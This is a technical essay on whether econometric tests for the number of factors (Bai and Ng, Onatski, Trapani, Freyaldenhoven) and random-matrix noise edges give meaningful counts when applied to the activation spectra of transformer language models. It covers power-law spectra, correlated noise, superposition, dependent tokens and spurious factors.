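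Onatski's gap-ratio test divides the same drop, 0.426, by the next gap, 0.159, which gives 2.68. The lowest critical value reprinted in *Iterative detection of global factors near the BBP phase transition* (2026) is 2.75, at the 15 percent level with an alternative of one factor, so the test cannot reject zero factors even at that lenient level. This does not show that the activations are noise, because the test detects only an abrupt change in the gaps.

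Onatski's 2005 rule estimates the noise edge by extrapolating from eigenvalues kmax + 1 and 2kmax + 1. In a power law with α = 0.8, the second is about 57 percent of the first for any kmax, so the estimated edge is about 1.7 times eigenvalue kmax + 1. About half of the first kmax eigenvalues exceed this edge, so doubling kmax roughly doubles the number of factors found. The counts in the table include the 1.6 percent markup. Under the 2010 rule, the count falls from four to one as the minimum gap δ rises from 0.05 to 0.2.

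Without chance variation in its 400 draws, Trapani's test would count 28 directions. With that variation, most runs would stop between 24 and 28, because many eigenvalues lie close to the cut-off and the first rejection ends the count. With ten million tokens and the same eigenvalues, the test's count would rise to 120, while IC₂ would still give 83.

IC₂ returns 83 directions for any upper bound between 83 and 4,092, and IC₁ and IC₃ also return 83. These directions explain only 35 percent of the variance, and the rule treats the other 65 percent as noise. The count also depends heavily on the free constant c in the penalty. Halving the penalty raises the count to 272, and doubling it lowers the count to 28, so there is no long stable range for the tuning method of Alessi and colleagues to use.

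*Determining the number of factors in a large-dimensional generalised factor model* (2022) remarks that Bai and Ng's criteria often overestimate the number of factors. That criticism makes sense only if there is a true number. When the eigenvalues decline continuously, with no gap, the penalty sets the cutoff.

### How the noise variance changes the count

The two noise-edge counts differ only in the estimate of the noise variance σ². The edge is 1.132 times σ² at this sample size. If σ² is the mean eigenvalue, 590 eigenvalues exceed the edge. The median eigenvalue is 0.00224, less than half the mean, and using it instead raises the count to 1,754.

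With a few strong factors and noise of equal variance, the median eigenvalue would estimate the noise variance better than the mean, because the factors inflate the mean but hardly affect the median. When the eigenvalues follow a power law, neither estimates a noise variance, because the small eigenvalues also differ from one another. More text does not solve this, because with unlimited tokens the edge falls to σ² and the mean-based rule counts all 689 eigenvalues above the mean.

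A researcher could also follow Johnstone's sequential procedure and re-estimate σ² from the remaining eigenvalues after each rejection. Each direction counted as a spike then lowers the estimate used in the next comparison. On this spectrum, the procedure would count about 3,700 of the 4,096 directions before stopping.

The estimate from the mean is also sensitive to a single large eigenvalue. If the first eigenvalue were 10 instead of 1 and the others stayed the same, the mean-based count would fall from 590 to 384. Trapani's test, which also divides by the mean, would find 18 directions instead of 28. IC₂ would still find 83 and the median-based rule 1,754, because the size of the first eigenvalue doesn't affect whether either rule counts the later ones.

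These differences matter because the noise edge is the only rule in this group that researchers already apply to language models. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) treats directions with eigenvalues above the edge as structured and task-relevant. Ettori (2026), in *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, compares hidden activations, including those of the language model BERT, with the same edge. Ettori treats the outliers as carrying causal information and shrinks the network by projecting it onto their directions. On the power-law spectrum, this approach would keep 14 percent of the directions if it used the mean and 43 percent if it used the median.

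The edge is a threshold on variance, so a direction can exceed it without being relevant to a task. Good performance by the compressed network is evidence that the retained directions are sufficient, but it does not confirm that the edge separates signal from noise.

*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) makes a weaker claim. It estimates σ² from the median and applies the edge to weight matrices, where the comparison is more natural because training usually starts from independent random weights. Even there, it uses the edge as a diagnostic and does not assume that components below it are pure noise.

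*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) studies covariance between tokens instead of coordinates, and looks for one dominant direction associated with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a very large share of attention. The direction must have an eigenvalue above the edge and, as a second check, align with the directions that the sinks produce. The result depends less on the edge's exact position than a count of all the outliers does.

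The noise variance also affects Bai and Ng's PC criteria, which estimate it by V(kmax). On the power-law spectrum, the PC version of IC₂ gives 86 factors with kmax = 100 and 146 with kmax = 500, because removing more components lowers the estimated noise variance.

*On estimation of the noise variance in high-dimensional probabilistic principal component analysis* (2013) corrects a downward bias in this kind of estimate and repeats Bai and Ng's simulations. With one true component, the corrected criteria found the right number almost surely for every panel size, while the original estimates varied between samples in 11 cases. The correction assumes equal variance in all noise directions, so it would not remove the dependence on kmax when the spectrum follows a power law.

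### How the exponent changes the comparison

The exponent 0.8 is only one value in the measured range, so the next table repeats four of the calculations with other exponents, again with 4,096 coordinates and a million tokens.

| α | Trapani, 400 draws | IC₂ | Noise edge, mean | Noise edge, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 13 | 33 | 758 | 1,665 |
| 0.8 | 28 | 83 | 590 | 1,754 |
| 1.0 | 35 | 147 | 406 | 1,809 |
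| 1.2 | 33 | 222 | 256 | 1,847 |

As the spectrum becomes steeper, the IC₂ count rises and the mean-based noise count falls, so the two rules give opposite answers about which of two models has more factors. If α rose from 0.6 to 1.0 between two layers, IC₂ would find more than four times as many factors in the later layer as in the earlier one, while the mean-based noise edge would find about half as many.

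This is because each rule compares an eigenvalue with a different part of the spectrum. A steeper decline puts more of the variance in the leading directions and less in the tail. IC₂ compares each eigenvalue with the variance that remains after it, so more directions pass when the tail is smaller. The mean-based noise edge compares each eigenvalue with the average of the whole spectrum, which the leading directions raise relative to the other eigenvalues.

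These calculations apply the power law to every eigenvalue, but Liu and colleagues fitted it only to a middle range. If a real spectrum has several unusually large leading eigenvalues, the ratio and gap counts could be completely different. The IC₂ count would change less because it depends mainly on the eigenvalues around its cut-off.

### Have researchers used the econometric tests on activations?

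No published study appears to have applied the tests of Bai and Ng, Onatski, Trapani, or Ahn and Horenstein to a language model's activations. The counts above therefore come from an idealised spectrum rather than one measured in a model.

Luo, Han and Yu (2025) come close in *Factor Augmented Supervised Learning with Text Embeddings*. They extract factors from text embeddings (vectors that represent whole documents) and cite most of these econometric tests. But their factors come from a neural network that may combine coordinates nonlinearly, and they point out that the number of factors has no clear meaning in such a model. They treat that number as a setting of the network and choose it by model selection, so it depends on the task as well as the embeddings.

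Psychometricians, who use factor analysis to study questionnaires, have compared their own counting rules on embeddings. *semanticfa* (2026) describes software that analyses the wording of questionnaire items without answers from respondents. On one inventory that was written to measure five domains, two rules found five factors, two found six and one found two. The software chooses the most common count and breaks ties in favour of the smaller, so it reported five.

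The two rules that chose six were effectively the same rule here. Both compare eigenvalues with a reference value. One always uses 1, and the other uses a value that can change but has a minimum of 1. After the software set aside the large first eigenvalue, the second rule's reference values came out below 1, so the software raised them to 1. Counting the two rules as one would make five the most common answer. The inventory's design is a separate reason to expect five factors, but nobody designed a residual stream to have a particular number of them.

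## Can the coordinates of a residual stream stand in for a cross-section?

The cross-section of an economic panel is the set of series observed at each date. When the factor tests are applied to activations, the N coordinates of the residual stream replace those series. The tests then need noise that is only weakly correlated between coordinates, and factors whose eigenvalues grow in proportion to N. A transformer's design gives little reason to expect weakly correlated noise, and a single model has a fixed width, so it offers no direct way to check how the eigenvalues grow.

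### Weak correlation and the choice of axes

Trapani states the condition on the noise directly: no eigenvalue of its covariance matrix may exceed some constant M, however large N becomes. Bai and Ng limit the covariances instead. If τᵢⱼ is the covariance between the noise in coordinates i and j, they require

(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ |τᵢⱼ| ≤ M

This average can stay small even when a block of coordinates has strongly correlated noise. Suppose 64 of 4,096 coordinates share the same noise, with variance 1, and the rest have independent noise of variance 1. The average is just under 2, but the largest eigenvalue of the noise covariance is 64. If the block always contains √N coordinates, the average stays below 2 as N grows, while the largest eigenvalue grows without limit. Bai and Ng note that a stricter condition, which caps the sum of |τᵢⱼ| over j for every i, keeps the largest eigenvalue bounded.

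Rotating the axes can change whether coordinates are independent, but it doesn't change the eigenvalues. If we rotate the earlier stream, which had one high-variance coordinate, so that this direction spreads evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, every pair of coordinates has a correlation of about 0.01, but the eigenvalues stay the same. The bound on the eigenvalues is therefore a more meaningful condition for a residual stream than independence between coordinates.

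The largest eigenvalue can be large even when pairwise correlations are small. If each of N coordinates has variance 1 and every pair has correlation ρ, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (N − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.01, it rises from about 9 for 768 coordinates to 165 for 16,384. The same can happen with a power-law spectrum. If we rotate the coordinates in the earlier j^(−0.8) example so that all 4,096 have equal variance, the root-mean-square correlation is about 0.07, but the largest eigenvalue is 187 times the average.

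In practice, training favours some axes over others. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, provisionally attribute this to Adam, a training algorithm that scales updates separately for each dimension. They also ruled out layer normalisation and limited numerical precision as causes. Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, reproduced the effect in a 12-million-parameter model. It disappeared when they replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent, which does not scale dimensions separately. They describe coordinates whose scales vary widely, so the simplest noise model's assumption of equal variances is unrealistic in the stream's own axes.

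### Does layer normalisation make activations nearly uncorrelated?

Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025) argue in *EigenTrack* that activations come close to meeting the conditions for the Marchenko-Pastur law. Their system detects hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements by a language model. It stacks the activations of recent tokens into a matrix, measures how far the matrix's spectrum is from the law, and passes this and other spectral measures to a small classifier.

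Ettori and colleagues argue that layer normalisation centres the activations and equalises their variance, that training makes them nearly orthogonal, and that networks are wide enough for random matrix theory to be accurate. They conclude that activations are weakly correlated across coordinates and that the Marchenko-Pastur law approximates their spectrum well.

Layer normalisation limits the total variance of the activations but not how it is distributed between directions. It works on one token at a time, subtracting the mean of the token's N coordinates, dividing by their standard deviation and multiplying each coordinate by a learned constant. The covariance matrix, by contrast, describes how coordinates vary across tokens. Suppose every token's vector is either u or −u, where half the entries of u are 1 and half are −1. Each vector already has mean 0 and variance 1 across its coordinates,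 so normalisation leaves it unchanged apart from the learned constants. But every pair of coordinates has correlation 1 or −1 across tokens, and if the two vectors are equally common, a single eigenvalue of N = 4,096 contains all the variance.

Many current models, including the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models that Ettori and colleagues test, divide by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. They normalise only the copy of the stream that each block reads, so the stream itself remains an unnormalised sum.

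Ettori and colleagues cite *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* in support of near-orthogonality. A low-rank layer writes to only a few directions, which makes the coordinates more dependent on one another. Some of this dependence is built into the architecture. Each attention head in Llama-3.1-8B produces 128 numbers per token, and a matrix spreads them over all 4,096 coordinates. The covariance matrix of one head's output therefore has at most 128 non-zero eigenvalues, whose average is at least 32 times the average over all 4,096. The MLP blocks also write to every coordinate through shared matrices. Adding the outputs of many heads and blocks can fill the remaining directions, but it does not by itself make the coordinates independent.

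A larger width makes the Marchenko-Pastur law more accurate if the matrix entries are independent, but it does not make them independent. As the example with ρ = 0.01 shows, the same small correlation produces a larger eigenvalue in a wider model.

The law is also hard to apply to EigenTrack's matrices, which combine several layers but cover few tokens. Shorter windows detected hallucinations better but took longer to process, and Ettori and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 tokens as a compromise. For 50 tokens and eight layers of 4,096 coordinates, independent noise would give 50 non-zero eigenvalues, with the largest only about 1.17 times the smallest. If the activations come from the residual stream, each layer's vector is a sum that includes the vectors of earlier layers, so the same coordinate is likely to be correlated across layers. The published formulas also do not subtract the average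 token vector, so anything constant across tokens adds a large eigenvalue.

On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the detector achieves an AUROC of 0.89 for hallucinations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But distance from the Marchenko-Pastur law can help a trained classifier even if the law describes neither kind of text. Ettori and colleagues report that factual text was clearly separated from this baseline. Hallucinated text was closer to it but also had larger leading eigenvalues, which is hard to explain as a simple drift towards noise. They also produced the hallucinated answers by asking questions unrelated to the passage, so the classifier may partly detect that mismatch.

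### What correlated noise does to the count

Trapani simulated panels with no factors to test whether different rules would return zero. In the hardest design, the noise in each series was its own random shock plus half of the shocks to its ten neighbours on each side, and it was also correlated over time. The tuned criterion of Alessi and colleagues, Onatski's 2010 estimator and the ratio rules of Ahn and Horenstein all systematically found factors. Trapani's test correctly found none about 95 percent of the time in its worst case, with 25 series and 100 dates.

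With 200 series, the largest noise eigenvalue in this design is about 20 times the average. With 200 dates as well, the cut-off in Trapani's preliminary test is about 61 times the average, according to the printed formulas. If the simulations used those settings, the test returned zero because its cut-off was high, not because it can distinguish correlated noise from factors. Trapani acknowledges that such strong correlation looks the same in the data as a weak common factor.

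The advantage would not carry over to a typical sample of activations. Suppose 4,096 coordinates have the same kind of noise, each sharing shocks with ten neighbours on each side. The largest eigenvalue is still about 20 times the average and would stay there if N grew, so the noise satisfies the assumptions and the correct number of factors is zero. But with a million tokens and 400 draws, Trapani's counting test would find well over 100 factors, because its cut-off is now about 13 times the average eigenvalue. IC₂ would find about 330 if the upper bound allowed that many.

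The theorems hold only in the limit. IC₂ will keep counting the largest of these noise eigenvalues until its cut-off, roughly ln N, exceeds 20, which would take about half a billion coordinates.

Bai and Ng's own simulations also show this problem. In one design with five true factors, they correlated the noise across a tenth of the series. With 100 series and 100 dates, IC₂ gave an average of 5.04 factors, but with 4,000 dates it gave 6.00. The extra dates roughly halve the cut-off, so an eigenvalue from correlated noise can exceed it. Adding series helped. With 1,000 series, 100 dates and a smaller share of correlated series, the average was 5.00. Bai and Ng therefore warn that N must be large relative to the number of correlated neighbours and that the correlations must not be too strong, and using more text satisfies neither condition.

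### More features than coordinates

An eigenvalue test can also miss structure. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions if each feature is rarely active, which the paper calls superposition. In the simplest arrangements, the features' directions form regular shapes.

Take three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

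w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Suppose the features are uncorrelated and their activity has the same variance v. The covariance matrix is then v times the sum of the three matrices wᵢwᵢ′. The sum's first diagonal entry is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, and its second is 0 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2. The off-diagonal terms, −√3/4 and √3/4, cancel. Both eigenvalues are therefore 3v/2, so the three features produce no spike, just as noise of equal variance would produce none.

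The data are still easy to tell apart from Gaussian noise. When features are rarely active, most points lie at zero or on one of three lines, whereas noise forms a round cloud. The covariance matrix does not capture this difference, so methods that look for sparse activity can find features that an eigenvalue test misses.

The same happens in larger spaces. If a million uncorrelated features with equal variance have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the population eigenvalues all lie between about 0.88 and 1.13 times the average. IC₂'s cut-off at a million tokens is 8.4 times the average, so it would count none of the features. More text would not help, because the true variance is nearly the same in every direction.

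Real features differ in how often they are active, which makes the eigenvalues unequal. If the variance of the first of the three features doubles, the eigenvalues become 2.5v and 1.5v, and the leading eigenvector points along that feature. A feature can therefore produce a large eigenvalue because it is common, even if it is no more meaningful than the others.

The directions of real features are not random either. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* points to features for the days of the week, which are arranged in a circle, and argues that such arrangements contain information that superposition alone does not explain. If seven equally common features are evenly spaced around a circle centred on zero, each of the two directions in that plane has a variance of 3.5v. A test that detects both directions will count two factors, although a researcher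 could describe the same structure as seven features or as one cyclic variable.

### Factors that affect only some coordinates

Some factors affect only part of the cross-section, which places them between pervasive factors and ordinary noise. *Factor Models with Local Factors* (Freyaldenhoven, 2021) analyses factors that affect about N^α of the N series, with α between 0 and 1. It is a later version of the 2019 paper that found a continuum of eigenvalues in economic data. Here α describes how many series a factor affects and is not the exponent of a power-law spectrum. The eigenvalue of such a factor grows like N^α, so a mixture of local factors can fill the gap between large and small eigenvalues.

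This makes the number of factors partly a matter of definition. If a factor affects only two series, we could equally well call it correlated noise between them. Freyaldenhoven proves that Bai and Ng's criterion eventually counts every factor with α above zero. At N = 4,096 and a million tokens, with factor and noise variances of 1, IC₂ would count a factor with a loading of 1 on just eight coordinates.

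Freyaldenhoven proposes counting only the factors that affect more than about √N series, which would be 64 of 4,096 coordinates. His statistical reason is that he can prove principal components estimate a factor consistently above this level. He also gives economic reasons. For example, investors can diversify away a risk that affects fewer than about √N assets, so it should not affect average returns. These economic reasons have no counterpart in a language model, whose output could depend on a direction that involves only 30 coordinates.

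To separate the two groups, Freyaldenhoven multiplies each eigenvalue by a measure of how concentrated its eigenvector is. If b̂ᵢ is the estimated loading of series i and z is close to √N, the statistic is

λ · [(1/z) Σ b̂ᵢ² over the z largest]² / [(1/N) Σ b̂ᵢ² over all i]

The recommended estimator chooses the number of factors at which the ratio of successive values is largest. In simulations with 300 series and 500 dates, there were six relevant factors, each affecting between about 31 and all 300 of the series. The recommended estimator gave 5.74 factors on average, compared with 4.81 for Onatski's 2010 estimator. The eigenvalue ratio gave one, and Bai and Ng's criterion gave 15, the upper bound. On 94 US macroeconomic series, the recommended estimator gave six factors, while the older rules gave three (Onatski), one (eigenvalue ratio) and eight (Bai and Ng).

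This gain depends on each series having a meaning of its own. When the noise has variance 1, a factor with a loading of 1 on 64 coordinates and a factor with a loading of 0.125 on all 4,096 each have an eigenvalue of 65. Freyaldenhoven's statistic is about 4,100 for the first and about 1 for the second, yet rotating the stream turns one into the other. In an economic panel, such a rotation would mix steel production with interest rates, and the result would be hard to interpret. In a residual stream, changing the weights to compensate for the rotation would leave the model's output the same. The statistic would be easier to justify for the neurons inside an MLP block, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives those axes a role in the computation.

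A similar limit applies to methods that use sparse loadings to interpret factors. *Can Principal Component Analysis Preserve the Sparsity in Factor Loadings?* (Wei and Zhang, 2024) shows that principal components largely preserve the sparsity of a weak factor's loadings even when stronger factors are present, but that loadings from weaker factors can contaminate the estimates for a stronger one. This result concerns rotations that mix the factors while the series stay fixed, so it does not cover a cross-section whose axes are themselves arbitrary.

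### Growth across models of different widths

For a pervasive factor, the eigenvalue λₚ must also grow roughly in proportion to N. A single trained model has a fixed width, so it cannot be used to test this.

If the average variance per coordinate stays the same, λₚ/N is proportional to the direction's share of the total variance. A factor is then pervasive if its share of the variance does not shrink towards zero as the model gets wider. One could test this by comparing models of different widths from the same family.

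The next table shows the results such a comparison would give if every model had a power-law spectrum with the same exponent. It lists the first eigenvalue as a multiple of the average eigenvalue and as a share of the total variance.

| Width (N) | Exponent 0.8: multiple | Exponent 0.8: share | Exponent 1.2: multiple | Exponent 1.2: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 66 | 6.4% | 236 | 23.0% |
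| 4,096 | 187 | 4.6% | 882 | 21.5% |
| 16,384 | 539 | 3.3% | 3,360 | 20.5% |

When the exponent is below 1, every direction's share shrinks towards zero, so no factor is pervasive. But the leading eigenvalues keep growing relative to the average, so they are not bounded noise either. When the exponent is above 1, every direction's share approaches a positive constant, so every direction is pervasive and the number of factors has no upper limit. For an exponent of 1.2, the first direction's share approaches about 18 percent and the second's about 8 percent.

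Neither case fits Bai and Ng's assumption that r does not depend on N or T. Econometricians have extended the method to let r grow with the panel, but the count would then describe a model of a particular size rather than a fixed set of shared influences. The exponents that Liu and colleagues measured range from about 0.6 to just over 1, so a small change could move a model from one case to the other.

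A real comparison would also be hard to interpret. The models that Liu and colleagues studied have between 768 and 1,600 coordinates, but they also differ in depth. Over that range of widths, an exponent of 0.8 would lower the first direction's share only from 6.9 to 5.7 percent. Differences in training could easily hide such a change, since batch size alone clearly altered the spectrum in their experiments. With a fixed number of tokens T, all the non-zero sample eigenvalues increase with N, as Bai and Ng point out, so a researcher would have to increase T along with N or use enough tokens to make sampling error negligible at every width.

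Each width also requires a separate training run, which produces new coordinates and possibly new features. The third direction in a small model may not correspond to the third direction in a large one. Unless directions can be matched across widths, a stable third eigenvalue share does not show that the same factor is growing.

### Random subsets of coordinates

Another approach takes less computation because it uses a single model. The researcher draws random subsets of n coordinates, computes the covariance matrix of each subset and checks whether the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to n. Alessi and colleagues use such subsets to tune their penalty.

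The trouble is that any large direction with evenly spread weights will pass. Freyaldenhoven notes that half the entries of an evenly spread eigenvector contain about half of its squared length. In general, n of N coordinates contain about n/N of it. If the eigenvalue is λ and the noise has variance 1, the largest eigenvalue of the subset's covariance matrix is therefore about

1 + (λ − 1) · n/N

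The following values ignore sampling error. They compare the earlier factor, which has a loading of 0.1 on every coordinate, with an evenly spread spike of 2.

| Coordinates in subset (n) | Factor with loading 0.1 | Spike of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 6.1 | 1.13 |
| 1,024 | 11.2 | 1.25 |
| 2,048 | 21.5 | 1.50 |
| 4,096 | 42.0 | 2.00 |

In both columns, the excess over 1 doubles whenever n doubles. This growth comes from the geometry of the eigenvector and would occur whether or not a wider model had a larger eigenvalue.

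If the spectrum follows a power law with an exponent of 0.8 and the eigenvectors are evenly spread, a random quarter of the 4,096 coordinates would have a first eigenvalue about 48 times the average, compared with 66 times for a separate model with 1,024 coordinates and the same exponent. In the subset test, the first eigenvalue would therefore appear to grow in proportion to N, although it grows more slowly across the family of models. The other large eigenvalues would also appear to grow in proportion to N, so the test can't determine how many factors there are.

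When a direction is concentrated on a few coordinates, the largest eigenvalue depends on which coordinates are sampled. In the stream with one coordinate of variance 42, a random half of the coordinates includes that coordinate half the time, so the largest eigenvalue is 42 in half of the subsets and 1 in the rest. A direction spread over many coordinates would give about 21 in every subset. The subset test can therefore detect when a large eigenvalue comes from a few high-variance coordinates, but inspecting the eigenvector's entries gives the same information with less computation.

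## What do dependent tokens and very large activations do to the count?

Neighbouring tokens resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number of independent draws. A few tokens also have activations hundreds of times larger than the rest and can dominate the covariance matrix. Either problem can produce large eigenvalues even when there are no factors.

### How many independent observations?

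Tokens from one document share a topic and a style, and attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so their activations are not independent. In the extreme case, every token in a document has the same noise. A million tokens from 500-token documents then contain 2,000 different noise vectors, each repeated 500 times. The repetition doesn't change the covariance matrix, so its eigenvalues are the same as for a sample with T = 2,000. For N = 4,096 and noise of variance 1, the noise edge rises from about 1.13 to 5.9, and the detection threshold rises from 1.06 to 2.4. A researcher who used the edge for a million independent tokens would count about 1,300 noise directions as structure.

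Most text is less extreme. Suppose the noise in each coordinate has correlation ρ between neighbouring tokens and ρˢ between tokens s positions apart. To estimate the covariance of two unrelated coordinates, we average T products, and products s positions apart have correlation ρ²ˢ. Adding up these correlations gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tokens that would estimate the covariance equally well:

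effective T = T(1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²)

The next table shows the result for a million tokens and 4,096 coordinates. The two middle rows treat the text as one long sequence.

| Dependence of the noise | Effective sample size | Noise edge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1.13 |
| ρ = 0.9 | 105,000 | 1.46 |
| ρ = 0.99 | 10,000 | 2.94 |
| Identical within documents of 500 tokens | 2,000 | 5.91 |

Putting the effective sample size into the usual edge formula only approximates the edge. For ρ = 0.99, it gives 2.7 instead of 2.94.

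Bai and Ng's IC₂ has a cut-off of 8.4 times the average at this size, so with documents of 500 tokens it still returns zero factors for any reasonable upper bound. If the noise is identical within documents of 1,000 tokens, the edge rises to 9.1 and exceeds the cut-off. Each noise direction IC₂ counts also lowers the remaining variance, so it would keep counting until it reached the upper bound. Using the effective sample size of 1,000 in the penalty would raise the cut-off to about 35 and bring the count back to zero.

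Bai and Ng's theorem allows weak dependence over time. Correlation that fades after a fixed number of dates in effect only divides T by a constant, which doesn't matter as T goes to infinity. In an actual sample, a constant of 500 or 1,000 can determine the count.

More documents help because each one brings new noise, but they reuse the same vocabulary, which limits the improvement. In Seddik's model of repeated token embeddings, with 4,096 coordinates and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the noise edge would not fall below about 1.38 times the noise variance, however many documents were added.

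### Spurious factors

When dependence between tokens lasts for much of the sample, it can create eigenvalues that grow in proportion to N, as those of pervasive factors do. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) describes this effect for random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step.

A random walk drifts slowly, so over a finite sample it usually resembles part of a slow wave. A hundred independent walks therefore all correlate with the same few waves, some positively and some negatively. Principal component analysis extracts these waves, which then look like common factors even though no shock affects more than one series. Checking the residuals does not reveal the mistake. Onatski and Wang warn that what remains after removing the false factors often looks free of random walks, as if a few common factors had caused most of the drift.

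The August 2026 revision of *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (Hamilton, Ma and Xi, 2022) includes a simulation of the effect. It uses 100 unrelated, standardised series, half of them random walks and half white noise (independent draws at each date). With 100 dates, the first three components explained 38 percent of the variance, and IC₂ gave two factors in 67 percent of the samples and at least three in the rest. The error was worse with 1,000 dates, where IC₂ gave at least three factors in 99 percent of the samples.

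Activations are not random walks across tokens, because text does not drift without limit, but weaker persistence can also produce spurious factors. *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (Onatski and Wang, 2024) studies series that return to their mean very slowly. In its main example, the correlation within each series takes at least a tenth of the sample to fade substantially, and the first component still explains 38 percent of the variance.

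They also recount an early warning from the economist Harald Uhlig, who in 2009 generated artificial series that were as persistent as 245 real macroeconomic series but independent of one another. The artificial factors explained a share of the variance so close to that of the real factors that Uhlig first suspected a coding error.

A sample of 2,000 unrelated documents is fairly safe from this problem, because correlation across a tenth of the sample would have to last for 200 documents. One long document is more vulnerable, because in a 100,000-token novel, activations along directions that track the setting or the speaker could stay nearly constant for 10,000 tokens. Onatski and Wang find very similar false factors when each series switches occasionally between two states, which reasonably describes a feature that stays active for a whole chapter.

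### Why one component dominates a random walk

The same effect appears when researchers follow a single vector through the layers of a model or the steps of training. In principal component analysis (PCA), the first component accounts for about 61 percent of the variance of a long random walk, even if the walk favours no direction, as Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) show in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*.

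The argument starts from n positions of a walk in a space with far more than n dimensions. Random steps in such a space are almost perpendicular to each other. If we rescale them to length 1, the matrix of their inner products is close to the identity matrix.

Let G be the n × n matrix of inner products between the positions, after subtracting their mean. It has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, apart from a factor of n. Taking differences between neighbouring positions recovers the steps, so G undoes a matrix of second differences, which has 2 on its diagonal (1 in the two corners) and −1 beside it. The eigenvectors of that matrix are cosine waves. The wave that completes k half-periods over the n positions has the eigenvalue

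2 − 2cos(πk/n) ≈ (πk/n)²

The matching eigenvalue of G is the inverse, n²/(π²k²). The eigenvalues of G add up to about n²/6, so component k has the share

(n²/(π²k²)) / (n²/6) = 6/(π²k²)

The shares are 60.8 percent for the first component, 15.2 percent for the second and 6.8 percent for the third. Onatski and Wang's results give the same shares when the number of dimensions and the number of steps grow at any relative rate. The walk can therefore have more steps than the space has dimensions, but its steps must spread over many directions.

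In Hamilton and colleagues' simulation, the first component explained 22.6 percent of the total variance, which is about 45 percent of the variance of the 50 random walks. The second figure is below 61 percent because standardising gives every walk equal weight. Without standardising, the walks that drift furthest count more, and the first component fits those especially well.

The residual stream is a running sum of layer outputs, so this mistake is easy to make when plotting one token's vector through the layers. If a model with 32 layers added random updates of equal size, the first component of the 33 positions would still explain 61 percent of the variance. It would change steadily with depth, while the second component would move one way until the middle layers and then back. The blog post *the purposeful drunkard* reports that such plots have been interpreted as two separate behaviours,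 one developing with depth and the other peaking in the middle. Real updates vary in size and depend on one another, so 61 percent is only a rough benchmark. A random walk simulated with the measured update sizes is a better one.

The same caution applies to a model's weights during training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the theory with a linear image classifier and ResNet-50, a larger image network. The variances of their components resembled those of a random walk with drift, which is a constant push in one direction. With enough steps, the first component follows the drift and the later ones behave like those of an ordinary random walk. A dominant first component may therefore reflect real progress in training, but a random walk alone can produce the smooth curves in the later components.

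### Prewhitening

Onatski and Wang advise researchers to compare results for the original series with those for their changes. In a running sum across layers, the change at each layer is that layer's output, so a researcher can run the analysis on the outputs directly. If a direction dominates the running sum but not the outputs, accumulation is the likely cause.

Prewhitening, a more flexible remedy, removes the part of each series that its own past predicts and keeps the forecast error. Hamilton and colleagues regress every series on its earlier values, without first deciding which series are random walks, and compute principal components of the errors. With forecasts one step ahead, IC₂ correctly gave a count of zero factors for the 100 unrelated series in every sample, even with only 100 dates. In another simulation, half of the series shared a single random-walk factor, and IC₂ gave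 a count of one for the errors of forecasts 24 steps ahead.

A forecast error 24 steps ahead can combine 24 separate shocks, so neighbouring errors overlap and remain correlated. At this horizon, IC₂ correctly found zero factors among the unrelated series in only 1 percent of samples with 100 dates, and it needed 800 dates to be right every time. But a longer horizon also makes extreme errors rarer, because each error adds up more shocks. In Hamilton and colleagues' example, 10 percent of the shocks have five times the usual standard deviation, and the chance of an error beyond four standard deviations falls from 1.4 percent at one step to 0.005 percent at 24 steps.

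For activations, removing slow changes can also remove the structure of interest. Suppose the earlier factor, with a loading of 0.1 on all 4,096 coordinates, represents the topic of the text and has a correlation of 0.99 between neighbouring tokens, while the noise is independent. Taking differences between neighbouring tokens reduces the factor's variance to 2 percent of its original value and doubles the noise variance. The factor's eigenvalue falls from 42 times the original noise variance to 1.4 times the new one, and IC₂ no longer counts the factor. If the noise is as persistent as the factor, taking differences shrinks both equally and the factor remains detectable.

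A simpler option is to use one token per document. This leaves the factor's variance unchanged and makes T a count of independent samples, but it discards most of the data. A researcher can also keep every token and build the dependence into the comparison, for example by shuffling whole blocks of text.

### False factors from extreme observations

Even independent observations can produce false factors if some of them are very large. A token with activation vector x adds xx′/T to the covariance matrix, a term whose only nonzero eigenvalue is |x|²/T. With 4,096 coordinates of variance 1 and a million tokens, a single token whose vector is 100 times the typical length would create an eigenvalue of about 41, close to the 42 of the example factor, which affects every token.

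In *The Spurious Factor Dilemma*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem for heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. In their model, each observation is a random direction, shaped by the covariance matrix, multiplied by a random length. They drew 500 observations of 500 variables with two true factors, whose population eigenvalues were 60 and 30. The sample eigenvalues of the factors were about 51 and 27, but a third eigenvalue, near 20, was also well above the rest. Standard rules based on gaps or ratios gave a count of three factors.

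Their test gives every observation a random weight and recomputes the eigenvalues, typically 200 times. Many observations contribute to a true factor, so the random weights largely cancel and its eigenvalue hardly changes. A false factor depends on one extreme observation, and its eigenvalue rises and falls with that observation's weight. The test statistic is

(variance of the eigenvalue / its squared mean) / (variance of the weights / their squared mean)

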